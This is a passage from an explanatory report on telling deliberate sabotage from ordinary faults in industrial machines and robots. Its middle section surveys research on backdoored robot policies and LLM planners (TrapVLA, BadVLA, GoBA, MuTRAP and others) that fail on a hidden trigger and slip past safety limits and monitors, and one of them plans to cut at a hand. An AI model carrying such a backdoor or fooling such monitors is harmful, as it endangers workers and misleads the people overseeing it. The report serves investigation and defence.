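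A US indictment of June 2021 accuses Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, and others of causing the two shutdowns, according to a Justice Department announcement reprinted by CSIAC, a US information centre for cybersecurity. The case has not gone to trial.

### The Newag trains

The Polish manufacturer Newag builds electric trains called Impuls. In 2022, several of them would not move after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them. SPS was an obvious suspect because it had just taken the trains apart and put them back together, and a mistake in reassembly would explain why they no longer worked.

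SPS couldn't find such a mistake, and it hired three analysts from Dragon Sector, a Polish security group. They extracted the software from the trains' control computers and studied what it did. In December 2023 they said publicly that the software immobilised a train under certain conditions, some of which depended on whether the train had been standing at a competing workshop. By their account, nothing was physically wrong with the trains, and the software was imitating a failure.

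Newag denies this, saying it did not put any function into its trains to stop them from running or to prevent other companies from servicing them. It has also questioned who might have altered the software. By the end of 2024 it had sued SPS and the analysts for copyright infringement and unfair competition.

The analysts can show by reading the software that it contains a condition that stops the train, but reading it can't by itself show who wrote that condition or when it was added. A copy of the software made at delivery and kept by someone with no stake in the dispute would help answer both questions, because an investigator could check whether the condition was already there. Anyone who accepts a new robot could keep such a copy for the same reason.

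A deliberate lock would not be sabotage if it were meant to prevent theft or unsafe repairs. But Newag denies installing any lock of the kind described, so it isn't defending one as a safety measure.

### Which evidence changed the diagnosis

| Case | What people saw | What they first blamed | How long that lasted | What changed the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, 2000 | Idle pumps, missing alarms, lost contact | Installation errors, software, a neighbouring system | About seven weeks | A log of radio messages and a renumbered station |
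| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Centrifuges that broke too often | Probably poor reliability | Not publicly established | Malware found on computers outside the plant |
| Triton, 2017 | One safety controller tripped, then six | Mechanical failure | Nine weeks until the second shutdown, and some time beyond it | Logs of changes, a program comparison and firewall records |
| Newag, 2022 (disputed) | Trains that would not move after servicing | The workshop's repair | Months | The analysts' study of the trains' software |

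Physical examination did not identify the saboteur's work in any of these cases. At Maroochy and Petro Rabigh, it showed that the suspected equipment was working properly, which was useful only to someone who then asked what else could explain the failure. Yager concluded that the bad messages must be coming from somewhere other than the pumping station he had examined. At Petro Rabigh in June, the plant restarted after engineers found nothing wrong with the controller.

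Records from outside the failed machine did more to establish the cause. The Maroochy log captured messages on the radio network, and Petro Rabigh's firewall recorded connections before they reached the engineering computer. A saboteur who controls a machine may be able to alter what it reports, but these records were kept elsewhere. The equivalent for the factory's arm would be a log, kept on a separate computer, of every software update and calibration change. An entry showing that someone altered the encoder's calibration at three in the morning would help investigators more than another inspection of the gearbox.

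This comparison covers only suspected interference in software or commands, which helps explain why software and communication records exposed it in all four cases. If a contractor had filed down a gear tooth, the firewall would have recorded nothing, and the physical examination might have been enough to identify the cause.

Recurrence also mattered, because a repeated failure gives people a reason to keep looking and a second event to compare with the first. At Maroochy the faults continued after a complete reinstallation. At Petro Rabigh the second shutdown led the plant to call in outside investigators.

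People sometimes have to act before anyone knows the cause. In the simulator study by Smith and colleagues, pilots qualified to fly the Airbus A320 received false information from the ground-proximity warning, the instrument landing system and the collision avoidance system. They could stop using a system they doubted and still land the aircraft, because a crew can look out of the window or fly another approach. But they lost some protection, because a collision avoidance system on standby can't warn of real aircraft.

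Petro Rabigh had a harder choice because the suspect equipment was the safety system itself. Management restarted the plant before the investigation was finished because every day of downtime was expensive. Aldossary was working near a unit that handles hydrogen sulphide, a gas that can kill immediately, and he knew the controllers meant to respond to a leak were under investigation. He told Rhysider that he walked outside and wondered whether he should be breathing the air. A factory can usually leave a suspect robot arm switched off behind its fence, so a careful investigation is much cheaper.

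### The cases that nobody recognised

These four cases are a biased sample, because sabotage can appear on such a list only if somebody eventually suspected it, investigated it and made the result public. If a saboteur caused a single failure and a technician replaced the part, the technician would log it as worn and nobody would correct the entry.

If the Triton attackers had left after 2 June 2017, the shutdown would probably still count as a mechanical failure. Langner's remark about the early version of Stuxnet also suggests that sabotage can be mistaken for a breakdown.

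Because the list includes only cases that investigators solved, the delays of seven weeks at Maroochy and nine at Petro Rabigh can't be used to estimate how long disguised sabotage usually lasts. Logs may also look more decisive than they are, because cases without logs are less likely to be solved. Nor can the list show how common sabotage is compared with ordinary faults, which an investigator needs to estimate before deciding how seriously to consider sabotage.

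There appears to be no confirmed public case of people mistaking the sabotage of a working robot for a breakdown. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that this has never happened. Maroochy Water Services, which a regulator was trying to prosecute, hired private investigators. Petro Rabigh, which lost an estimated $938,000 in revenue in ten days, flew in specialists. A factory whose arm drops one part in twenty loses some parts and an afternoon of a technician's time, so it has little reason to pay for an investigation that could reveal sabotage.

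## Hidden failures in trained robot policies

The analysts who studied the Newag trains could point to a condition in the software that stopped a train. A trained policy has no such line of code, because it is a large set of numbers, adjusted during training until the robot's movements match the demonstrations. Nobody can tell by reading the numbers what the robot will do when a mug is beside the tray. If the fault in the factory's arm is in its policy, the engineers may have to infer it from the arm's behaviour.

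### Good performance with one exception

A success rate is an average over the conditions in which someone tested the robot. Conditions that never came up in the tests don't affect it, so a policy can score almost perfectly and still fail every time in one rare situation. Suppose a backdoored policy succeeds at a rate *s* when the trigger is absent (its clean performance) and at a rate *t* when the trigger is present, and that the trigger is present in a fraction *q* of rollouts. Its overall success rate is

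(1 − *q*) × *s* + *q* × *t*.

If *q* is very small, the overall success rate is close to *s*, however bad *t* is. Before last week the factory's arm dropped one part in 500, so *s* was 99.8%. If the trigger was in view for one pick in 5,000, and a backdoor made the arm drop nine in ten of those parts, the overall rate would fall only to 99.78%. At 2,000 picks a day, that adds about one drop every three days to the four a day that the arm already made.

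A steep drop in performance under one condition is not enough to show sabotage, because policies that nobody has tampered with can fail this way too. The performance of the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* fell to 9.8% when the camera moved, although nobody had planted that weakness.

Someone can plant a backdoor by tampering with a robot's training, long before the robot arrives. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, point out that training data, demonstrations and ready-made models may come from third parties whom the buyer can't fully trust. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *BadVLA*, consider a company that pays an outside firm to do the expensive training. In both situations the person responsible may never have entered the factory, so an engineer who asks who touched the arm last week could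 miss them, even if an update that week delivered the tampered policy.

### Why the safety limits don't help

An industrial arm's controller enforces limits on the position, speed, acceleration and torque of each joint, and on contact forces. If the policy commands a movement outside these limits, the controller may scale it back, reject it or stop the arm. But none of these quantities depends on where a part belongs. The fingers open the same way over the tray as over the floor, and neither movement exceeds a limit. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues give examples of a robot smoothly dropping a workpiece, inserting a battery the wrong way round or putting an object into the wrong container.

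The limits also affect which planted faults an owner is likely to see, because the wrong actions they let through tend to look like mistakes in the task. The detector that Alemzadeh and colleagues built for a surgical robot would also miss an action such as gently dropping a screw, because it checks for sudden jumps.

Another type of monitor learns what camera images or the policy's internal signals normally look like and raises an alarm when they change. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues argue that it can miss a trigger that looks ordinary in its surroundings. They did not test existing monitors of either type against their attack, so both arguments rest on reasoning about what the monitors measure. That reasoning is hard to fault for physical limits but less certain for learned monitors, because the result would depend on the particular monitor and trigger.

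Physical limits are still worth having, because an arm that can't exceed a set force will do less damage if it hits someone, whatever its policy outputs.

### Dropped parts on two industrial arms

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested their attack on two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. In one task the arm sorted screws into two containers by colour. In the other, which they call machinery boxing, it moved items from a table to a tray. The policy turned camera images into movements, and the trigger was an object in the camera's view. They ran ten rollouts in each condition.

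| Task | Arm | Successes in 10 without the trigger | Attacker-chosen failures in 10 with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour sorting | FANUC | 8 | 9 |
| Colour sorting | xArm 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Machinery boxing | FANUC | 10 | 9 |
| Machinery boxing | xArm 6 | 9 | 8 |

In photographs of the triggered rollouts, the arm picks up a black screw or some blue solder wire and lets go of it during the lift. The factory's engineers have been watching much the same thing for a week. But in the written description, the sorting attack sends an object to the wrong target, and the other attack puts it in the wrong place. An engineer who saw a dropped screw would probably check the grip, but one who found a screw in the wrong container would doubt the robot's colour recognition. The published counts don't show how many failures were of each kind.

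Zhang, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the backdoor did not harm ordinary performance, but they tested no uncompromised policy for comparison. Without that comparison, the two failures in ten on the FANUC sorting task could be normal for a policy of this type or a side effect of the tampering. Some of the triggered failures could also have come from the mere presence of a new object, since a change in the scene can disrupt even an uncompromised policy.

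*BadVLA* reports that comparison, though only in simulation. On a standard set of tasks, unmodified policies succeeded in 93% to 98% of rollouts with the trigger present. The backdoored policies succeeded in 93% to 100% of rollouts without the trigger and in 0% to 5% with it. The two industrial arms involved different policies and triggers, but these results make it less likely that an unfamiliar object alone explains the arms' failures.

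### How little ten rollouts prove

A robot policy that succeeds in ten trials out of ten may still fail about one time in four. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten successes in a row is *p*¹⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 74%. That is the lowest true rate consistent with the result at the usual 95% confidence level (a one-sided bound). For eight successes out of ten, the same method gives a lower bound of about 49%.

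The factory's arm, which now drops one part in twenty, would have a 60% chance of completing ten picks without a drop. At its old rate of one in 500, the chance was 98%. A ten-pick test would often fail to distinguish the healthy arm from the faulty one, and a fault that appears only under a rare trigger would be even harder to detect.

Ten rollouts are much better for showing that a known trigger matters. The least clear results in the table are for FANUC colour sorting, which failed twice without the trigger and at least nine times with it, and xArm machinery boxing, which failed once without it and at least eight times with it. For each task, if the trigger made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which is standard for small samples). This assumes that the rollouts were independent, but repeated trials with one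 robot and one set-up may not be.

An engineer who already suspects a particular object can learn a lot from twenty picks, ten with it and ten without, but an engineer with no suspicion learns very little from them.

### A trigger in the robot's own past

The trigger can be something that a camera could not record. In *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2025), a particular sequence of the robot's own recent actions triggers an emergency stop.

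Obidov and colleagues simulated three models of four-legged robot. Each robot had four minutes to leave a room with one, two or four doors. A laser scanner measured the room, software summarised where the openings were, and a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text, chose the next movement. They tried three LLMs and ran every combination of robot, room and LLM ten times with the trigger and ten times without it.

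Their results add up to 270 rollouts with the trigger, and the robot was still in the room at the end of 269 of them. In the other, the robot started so close to a door that it got out before the experimenters introduced the trigger. Without the trigger, the robot left the room in 240 of 270 rollouts.

These figures depend on what counted as an activation. Obidov and colleagues recorded a successful attack whenever the robot failed to leave in time, but it also failed to leave in 30 of the rollouts without the trigger, about 11%. Ordinary failures at that rate can't explain 269 failures in 270 rollouts with the trigger, but the count does not distinguish a planted stop from a robot that got lost. The experiment also did not include an unmodified controller. The 30 failures may be normal for these LLMs, or the trigger may have appeared on its own in a few of them.

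The main unknown in the study is how often the sequence would occur on its own. The experimenters inserted it into the robot's record of past actions after its first twenty steps, rather than waiting for the robot to produce it. They wanted a sequence that was rare in normal operation but could still plausibly occur. The results show that the controller follows the planted rule almost every time the condition is met. They can't show whether a robot in use would meet the condition every day or once in ten years, which would make a large difference to its owner.

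This fault also differs from the others in this section because Obidov and colleagues put it in the written instructions that the controller's supplier gives the LLM, and left the trained model unchanged. Anyone with access to those instructions could read the condition in plain language, much as the analysts read the trains' software. But the study assumes a customer who uses the controller over a network and can't see the instructions. To find the fault, the customer would mainly need the supplier's cooperation or a contract that gave an auditor access.

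An observer would see a robot walk normally and then stop, which a lost connection, an empty battery or a protective stop could also explain. Searching the room for a suspicious object wouldn't help, because the trigger is a sequence of the robot's own movements. An engineer could notice that the same movements came before every stop, but only if the robot had logged its actions.

### What a person watching would think

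*Vision-Language-Action Safety (2026)*, a survey of attacks on VLA models, sorts the effects of a backdoor into untargeted deviation, targeted hijacking and drift over time. These categories describe what the attacker achieves and are less useful to an investigator. A gripper that opens at the wrong moment and an arm that attacks someone with a knife can both be targeted, but a bystander would suspect a crime only in the second case.

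An early release is probably the least suspicious effect of a backdoor. *DropVLA* (Xu et al., 2025) presents an attack that makes a policy perform a single wrong action, such as opening the gripper. *TMT* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, reproduced this attack in simulation and describes a robot that can't keep hold of things and may repeatedly try to grasp them. An engineer would reasonably check the gripper first, then wonder whether the policy was just poor.

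The attack in *BadVLA* disrupts the policy without aiming for a particular wrong action, so the arm moves incoherently or wanders off. Since healthy policies also fail this way in unfamiliar scenes, most people would probably blame the policy or the scene. The sudden drop from 95% success to zero could reveal the attack, but only to someone who had noticed which object was in view each time.

A robot can also just stop working. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) used a small VLA model and a real pick-and-place task to study a backdoor that disables a robot on command. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes a related attack that uses altered images instead of a backdoor to make a robot ignore its instructions and freeze. Many operators would restart the robot before suspecting sabotage.

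Most of these attacks resemble ordinary failures largely by accident. *TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of fault mimicry in a trained policy because it produces the resemblance deliberately. It imitates four common errors: closing the gripper too early, grasping to one side of the object, letting go too early and letting go in the wrong place. A particular wording in the instruction triggered each error.

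They tested the policy on a real six-joint arm that picked up an eggplant or a cup, with 30 rollouts in each condition. The chosen error occurred in 93% to 100% of the rollouts with the trigger. Without the trigger, the backdoored policy succeeded in 93% of rollouts with the eggplant and 100% with the cup, compared with 97% and 100% for an unmodified policy. The eggplant results differ by one rollout out of 30, which is no evidence that the backdoor harmed ordinary performance.

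The sideways grasp would be especially confusing in the factory, because a worn wrist gearbox or a bumped encoder could also cause it. But a bumped encoder would normally shift every grasp, while this backdoor shifts only those that follow the trigger. Liu and colleagues also counted an error only if it occurred near the position they had chosen. A policy struggling with a difficult scene might be expected to miss by varying amounts, so grasps that are either normal or wrong by the same distance would deserve a closer look.

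Fetching the wrong object is more suspicious. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents GoBA, an attack that gives the robot a different goal. According to *TMT*, each movement can look normal by itself, as the arm approaches an object or opens its gripper much as it would without the attack. A passer-by would think the robot was working well unless they knew it had been told to do a different task.

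That person could still find an innocent explanation, because policies sometimes confuse objects and people sometimes give unclear instructions. A single wrong object is weak evidence of sabotage, but confusion would be harder to believe if the robot went for the same wrong object every time and it looked nothing like the right one. The *TMT* experiments also included this attack on a real arm with four pick-and-place tasks, so the behaviour isn't limited to simulation.

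*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that compromises a task planner, an LLM that breaks a request into steps for the robot to carry out. In a demonstration with a real arm, the robot was asked to serve an apple. It put a toy apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and cut at a toy hand. An ordinary planning error might leave out a step or choose the wrong tool, but it is hard to think of one that would produce this sequence.

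Across seven LLMs, the compromised planner wrote the harmful steps in 97% to 100% of triggered requests. These figures come from written plans, and nobody measured how often the real arm would have completed the attack. The test on the arm showed only that a robot could carry out such a plan. The project's web page, *Demo Videos of MuTRAP*, shows one malicious run and one harmless run on the hardware.

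Even this planner could pass as normal until someone used the trigger. Al Nahian and colleagues tested five LLMs on six simulated household tasks before and after the attack, without using the trigger, and the average success rate rose slightly for all five. But success on some individual tasks changed much more. One LLM's average rose from 68.8% to 70.7%, while its success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5% and its success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. Comparing the planners task by task would have shown that they were different, but not that either was malicious, because harmless retraining can also make a model better at some tasks and worse at others.

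| Attack | What the robot does | What an observer would probably suspect first | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DropVLA* | Opens the gripper at the wrong time | A weak grip or a poor policy | Simulation, in *TMT* |
| *TrapVLA* | Grasps or releases too early or to one side | A poor policy, bad calibration or wear | Simulation and a real arm |
| *BadVLA* | Moves incoherently and fails the task | A policy that can't cope with the scene | Simulation |
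| *Silent Sabotage* | Stops | A lost connection or a protective stop | Simulation |
| GoBA | Pursues a different goal | A misunderstood instruction, then perhaps interference | Simulation and a real arm |
| *MuTRAP* | Cuts at a hand | Malice | Written plans, with a demonstration on a real arm |

The order is a judgement based on what the robots did, and it can change with the task. A dropped screw is a nuisance, but *TMT* gives the example of a robot that suddenly drops a knife, which would alarm people even if the cause were a worn finger pad.

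An investigator might also face other kinds of attack. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is a state of the robot itself, so there is no odd object to notice. *SilentDrift*, by Xu, Shang and colleagues, describes small errors that add up over a series of movements. *FlowHijack*, by An, Luo and colleagues, extends backdoors to a newer type of policy that generates smooth, continuous motion. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) show that recordings of safe behaviour can lead to unsafe policies if a world model, a program that predicts how a scene will develop, uses them to generate further training data.

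### Whether an engineer could tell

Liu and colleagues argue that their attack is hard to detect because the failures resemble natural errors. Their experiments measured whether the robot made the chosen error, not whether the error would mislead anyone. Neither they nor Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, Obidov and colleagues, or Al Nahian and colleagues report asking engineers to diagnose the failures without telling them the cause. The two studies of the RAVEN II surgical robot also did not establish whether the failures would mislead anyone.

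In a simple blind test, engineers would receive videos and logs of planted and ordinary failures from the same robot, in random order, and name the most likely cause of each. They would need the logs because an early release that looks innocent on video might look odd when compared with the recorded instructions. The experimenters would need to count both the sabotage that engineers missed and the ordinary failures they blamed on sabotage, since an engineer who suspected sabotage every time would never miss a case.

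Collecting enough ordinary failures would be the hard part. On the arm that Liu and colleagues used, the unmodified policy failed once in 60 rollouts, so the engineers would have only one ordinary failure to compare with all the planted ones. To get more, they would first have to run the unmodified policy for much longer, or deliberately wear down the arm's finger pads and change the lighting.

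## Preserving the records and comparing them

When a robot arm starts dropping parts, engineers should save whatever records they can before anyone restarts, repairs or updates the arm. Many technicians would restart it first, which may get the line moving again but also erases evidence that could have helped distinguish a software bug from an intrusion.

Before that, they have to stop the arm and keep people away from it. On most industrial arms the emergency stop cuts power to the motors but leaves the controller running, so they can usually make the arm safe without losing the data in the controller's memory. Someone should also check whether the law requires the factory to report the incident, since the deadline can be short.

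### What to save before a restart

Forensic investigators save the records that disappear soonest before the more durable ones, a rule they call the order of volatility. For the factory's arm, the order would be roughly this:

| Save, in order | What it could show | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory and running processes | A program that is running but is not on the disk; open connections to other computers | A restart or power cut |
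| 2. Sensor and command logs | Whether the fingers opened on command | The robot overwrites old entries as it works |
| 3. Camera frames | The light, the objects in view and the position of the part at each drop | Overwriting, or nobody set the system to store them |
| 4. Software, policy, settings and calibration values | Whether any of them differs from the approved version | An update, reinstallation or recalibration |
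| 5. Network records | Which computers connected to the robot, and when | Firewalls delete old entries |
| 6. Maintenance history | What people changed, and in what order | Missing entries and fading memories |
| 7. Any removed part | Wear, a wrong part or tool marks | Cleaning, repair or scrapping |

The order can change with the equipment. If the firewall keeps its logs for only three days, someone should copy them at the start while a colleague works on the robot.

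Copying the memory is often the hardest step, because many robot controllers are closed systems and the owner may need the manufacturer's help. If that help isn't available, the engineers can still save a list of running programs and open connections, and photograph the screens. They should then disconnect the network cable, because an intruder with remote access could delete evidence, as someone did at Petro Rabigh.

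If the drops stop after a restart, the cause probably depended on something temporary. A timing error could have built up over weeks of running, or an intruder's program could have existed only in memory. The restart would have removed either one, so the engineers could no longer tell which it was.

The engineers should calculate a cryptographic hash of each software and policy file. A hash is a short string that a standard procedure computes from the file's contents. Changing a single number in the policy changes the hash, and with a modern procedure nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. If the hash matches the one the supplier published for that version, the factory has the file the supplier released. The match doesn't show that the release was harmless, because a policy with a backdoor planted during training would also match. Hashes of the saved logs, kept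 away from the robot, let the engineers show later that nobody has edited the copies.

A removed part needs similar care. A technician who wipes a gearbox clean may throw away metal particles that would have helped show how it wore. The engineers should label the part, leave it dirty and write down who has handled it. If the gearbox is still in the arm, they should leave it there until someone has measured the joint, because taking it out can disturb the alignment they want to examine.

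### Recorders for robots

Investigators have an easier job if the robot has a purpose-built data recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for such a recorder, modelled on aircraft flight recorders. The standard is for robots that interact with people, but much of it would suit a factory arm. The ethical black box stores sensor readings, motor commands and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for those decisions. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot's work.

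For each motor, the draft has separate fields for the demanded and actual values. Engineers can start with the gripper and its wiring if the gripper opened without a command, or with the software if a command came first. The draft also has fields for the robot's clock and the recorder's clock, which may differ. An arm that makes 2,000 picks in 24 hours makes one about every 43 seconds, so if a clock were wrong by a minute, engineers would match a drop with the command for a different pick.

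The draft would need to be stricter for a sabotage investigation. It makes the motor and sensor fields optional, so a recorder could comply without storing any of them. It also protects each record with a non-cryptographic checksum. This can reveal accidental damage, but someone who deliberately altered a record could calculate a new checksum to match.

When the storage is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest records. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. Neither would be long enough to cover the drops at the factory, which began last week. Brockmann and colleagues logged 130 signals 500 times a second, or about 22 gigabytes a day at four bytes per value. A one-terabyte disk would hold about six weeks of such data, although camera images would need much more space.

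Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tested a recorder in a staged accident. A volunteer wearing an exoskeleton, a wearable robot that helps move the arms, played a warehouse worker. In the story, the worker scuffled with a colleague, went back to work alone, and ended up unconscious after a box fell on him. His manager thought he had been too upset to control the exoskeleton properly. Two volunteer investigators interviewed everyone and examined the log, which held 12 values for each second. All 12 values went to zero at the time of the fall, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power.

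They were much less sure whether the worker had pushed his colleague in the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement at that moment, but a real, unplanned fault had kept the recorder from capturing the muscle sensors' data.

Even the confident conclusion would not be enough to establish sabotage. The experimenters had disconnected the power themselves, as the scenario required, but a dead battery would have produced the same zeros. One reading a second would also be too slow to capture the millisecond jumps that Alemzadeh and colleagues studied in a surgical robot.

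### Reconstructing a crash

Researchers have developed more detailed reconstruction tools for drones. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *From control model to program* that ordinary flight logs record only high-level control states and events, so the logs often aren't enough to explain a crash that began in the control program. Their tool, MAYDAY, helps trace such a crash back through the program. *ROCAS* (2024), a study of accidents with self-driving cars, notes that MAYDAY can identify a suspicious block of code but not the specific line or setting. That would be a serious gap in the factory, where a single calibration value could be the cause.

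Kim and colleagues also found four bugs that developers had recently patched but that still left drones vulnerable. Investigators therefore cannot rule out a bug just because it is listed as fixed in an update's notes.

RVPlayer, another tool that *ROCAS* describes, records the combined effect of disturbances such as gusts of wind and reapplies it in a replay. An investigator can then change one thing, such as restoring an old setting, and see whether the drone still crashes. If it doesn't, the newer setting probably contributed to the crash, though the replay can't show why someone changed it. A picking arm would be harder to replay faithfully, because whether it drops a part may depend on how light reflects off that part.

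Some drones keep learning in flight, so a crash can destroy the only copy of the latest model. *FIRA*, by Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, presents a tool that sends data from the drone while it is still flying. The tool maps how the model affects the rest of the drone and later reconstructs the model from recorded activity inside its neural network (*USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix*, 2026). Investigators can then look for signs that someone tampered with the training. Georgia Tech, where the tool was developed, reports that the tool distinguished attacks from environmental and mechanical causes on several types of drone. The announcement gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how far an investigator could rely on the result.

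The policy file is still on the controller, so the factory's engineers can copy it instead of reconstructing the policy. They have to do this before another update replaces the file.

### What EU law will require

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery, which covers industrial robots, will make some of these records compulsory. Machines will have to collect evidence of interventions in their software, whether legitimate or not, and of changes to the software or its configuration. They must also be able to identify the installed software they need to operate safely. For safety software, the regulation requires a log of interventions and of versions uploaded after the machine went on the market, available for five years after each upload.

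These rules apply from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers can sell robots under the older Machinery Directive, which has no such requirement. The factory's arm, in use for eight months, was sold under that directive.

The new records would help answer questions such as who changed the calibration last Tuesday. But an authorised update containing a tampered policy would appear in them as a legitimate change. The regulation also limits the purpose of the five-year log to showing national authorities that the machine complies. A factory that wants to use the log in its own investigation should therefore agree on access when it buys the robot.

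### When the robot's own data is false

A recorder that takes its data from the robot is only as trustworthy as that data. In *CORMAND2*, Pu, He and colleagues (2024) analysed more than three million data packets exchanged with seven industrial robots from six manufacturers, then demonstrated an attack that changed how the robots worked while the supervisory computer received movement data that looked normal. Tests on all seven robots confirmed that the attack could harm production. The researchers point out that existing detection systems assume the movement data they receive is authentic.

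The same assumption could mislead an investigator who had only the robot's logs. If the logged joint positions look perfect but parts still land on the floor, someone needs to measure the movement independently, for example with a camera above the conveyor or a distance sensor beside the tray. The camera should store its recordings on a separate computer with different passwords.

A disagreement between the camera and the robot doesn't prove that anyone falsified the data, since a bumped encoder could cause one too.

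### Following one measurement through the software

A physical record can show that something went wrong, and a digital record may show where it started. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, compare the two in systems that manage small power sources such as rooftop solar panels and household batteries. A measurement travels from a device over the network to a management program, which makes calculations and sends a command back. Their method follows that route:

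1. The analyst reads in the incident report which measurement was abnormal and finds the program variables that hold it.
2. A tracing procedure works backwards from these variables to the places where data enters the program, and forwards to the command it sends out. This is a form of taint analysis, in which any value that the program calculates from a suspect value becomes suspect too.
3. The procedure removes the less important points from the resulting map. In the case studies, this reduced it from 57 points to 41.
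4. The analyst uses the recorded sequence of events to choose the path that is relevant to the incident.
5. An automated comparison checks whether the measurement is the same in the field device, the network packet and the program's log, and whether it is unusual by past standards. It also checks whether each later value on the path changes as the earlier ones would lead the analyst to expect.
6. The analyst decides on the most likely cause.

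Ahsan and colleagues worked through five cases in which they knew the cause:

| Case | Actual cause | What the records showed | Analyst's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary fault | The same abnormal value in all three places, with the expected effects in the program | Ordinary fault |
| 2 | False data inserted on the network | About 1,156,740 in the field, but 1,430,308 in the packet and the program's log | False data |
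| 3 | Corrupted program memory | Normal measurements, then an unexpected change inside the program | Corrupted memory |
| 4 | Corrupted program memory | Matching but somewhat unusual measurements, then an unexpected change inside the program | Corrupted memory |
| 5 | Ordinary fault, with a packet altered to mislead | About 1,972,302 in the field, but 1,896,739 in the packet and the program's log | False data (wrong) |

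Case 4 shows why the analyst has to trace the value inside the program. The measurements were slightly unusual and all three records agreed, so an analyst who stopped there might have blamed an ordinary fault. In case 3, Ahsan and colleagues cite the pattern for a mismatch between the packet and the program's log, but they list the received values as consistent in their sequence of events. This slip doesn't affect the conclusion, which depends on the later change inside the program.

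In case 5, an attacker changed the packet by less than 4%. The analyst blamed the tampering for the failure, although it was not the cause. In the factory, an edited log could distract the engineers from a worn gearbox in the same way.

The opposite mistake also seems possible, though Ahsan and colleagues did not test it. The analyst in case 1 blamed an ordinary fault because all three records matched and the program behaved as expected. The records would also match if someone had deliberately damaged the equipment, or falsified the measurement before it reached any of them.

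The five cases show how the reasoning works but don't measure how often it is right. Ahsan and colleagues wrote the event sequences themselves, based on how such events appear in practice, and report no accuracy rate. The method also needs detailed program logs and a history of normal operation, and a person still has to choose the path and draw the conclusion. Moderate clock errors have little effect because the method relies on the order of events, but missing measurements or network packets could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

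### Combining network and process signals

*CyPhERS* (Müller, Bao and colleagues, 2023) compares physical and network data without tracing the program's calculations. It learns what each signal looks like in normal operation and flags deviations, noting whether a value is too high or too low and whether readings have frozen or gone missing. Together the flags form an event signature, which an operator or a program can compare with known signatures.

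Flags in the physical signals alone point to a physical failure. Physical flags together with network flags that include suspicious activity, such as contact with an unknown device, point to an attack with physical effects. Network flags without suspicious activity suggest that a network device has failed.

Müller and colleagues demonstrated this on recordings from a laboratory system that moves water between eight tanks. The recordings included 20 attacks and nine physical faults. When water leaked between two tanks, one level was too low and the other too high, while the network looked normal. In one attack, two controllers began communicating with an unknown device, and then one tank overfilled while another ran low.

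They report that the signatures identified all the types of attack and fault in the recordings. But some labels in the dataset were wrong, so they judged the results qualitatively instead of calculating success rates. They also matched the signatures by hand. Some attacks disturbed the water levels into the next cycle, which made it harder to recognise a simultaneous physical fault. An investigator could face the same problem in the factory if an intrusion and ordinary wear overlapped.

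The rule for physical failures is risky in a sabotage investigation, because filing down a gear tooth or installing a tampered policy from a memory stick might produce no network flags.

Neither Müller and colleagues nor Ahsan and colleagues tested their methods on robots. The water system repeated a simple cycle, and Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the method must be demonstrated separately on less predictable processes. A robot arm running a trained policy may be less predictable, because its movements vary from one pick to the next.

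### Comparing the records of the dropped parts

The factory's engineers can make a simpler comparison by hand. Once they have saved the existing records, they can run the arm again for a day with an independent camera above the conveyor. At the current rate they would see about 100 drops, which they can compare with 100 successful picks from the same day. They can align the camera's clock with the robot's by using the arm's first movement that morning, which appears in both the video and the robot's log.

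Suppose the camera shows the fingers opening before they reach the tray. If the log contains no command to open, the gripper may have failed, or the log may be incomplete or false. If the controller sent a command that the policy never gave, the engineers should examine the controller's software, which may have changed in last week's update. If the policy gave the command, they should look at the picture it received just before. If a reflection from the new lamp appears before most drops but few successful picks, it may be causing the drops. That would not rule out sabotage, because a backdoor could use a reflection as its trigger.

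Now suppose the fingers stay closed but hold the part by its edge, while the encoders record a properly centred grip. Either the position readings or the calibration that interprets them is then probably wrong. The engineers can compare the current calibration values with an old backup and look up when they changed. If they changed during the contractor's visit and the work order has a matching entry, there is an ordinary explanation that the engineers could check with the contractor. A change two days later with no work order would be more suspicious, although it could still be an unrecorded repair. The network records might show which computer made the change.

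If the calibration values have not changed, the gearbox may be worn or the encoder may have moved on its mount. The software records look the same in both cases, so someone has to measure the joint.

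## What physical measurements can and cannot show

The factory's engineers have no second arm to compare the joint's measurements with, so they use a model that predicts how a healthy arm would move. They then look at the residuals, which are the differences between the readings and the predictions. A large residual can show that something is wrong with the arm, and several together can often show where. It is much harder to tell from residuals whether somebody caused the problem.

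### Comparing the arm with its model

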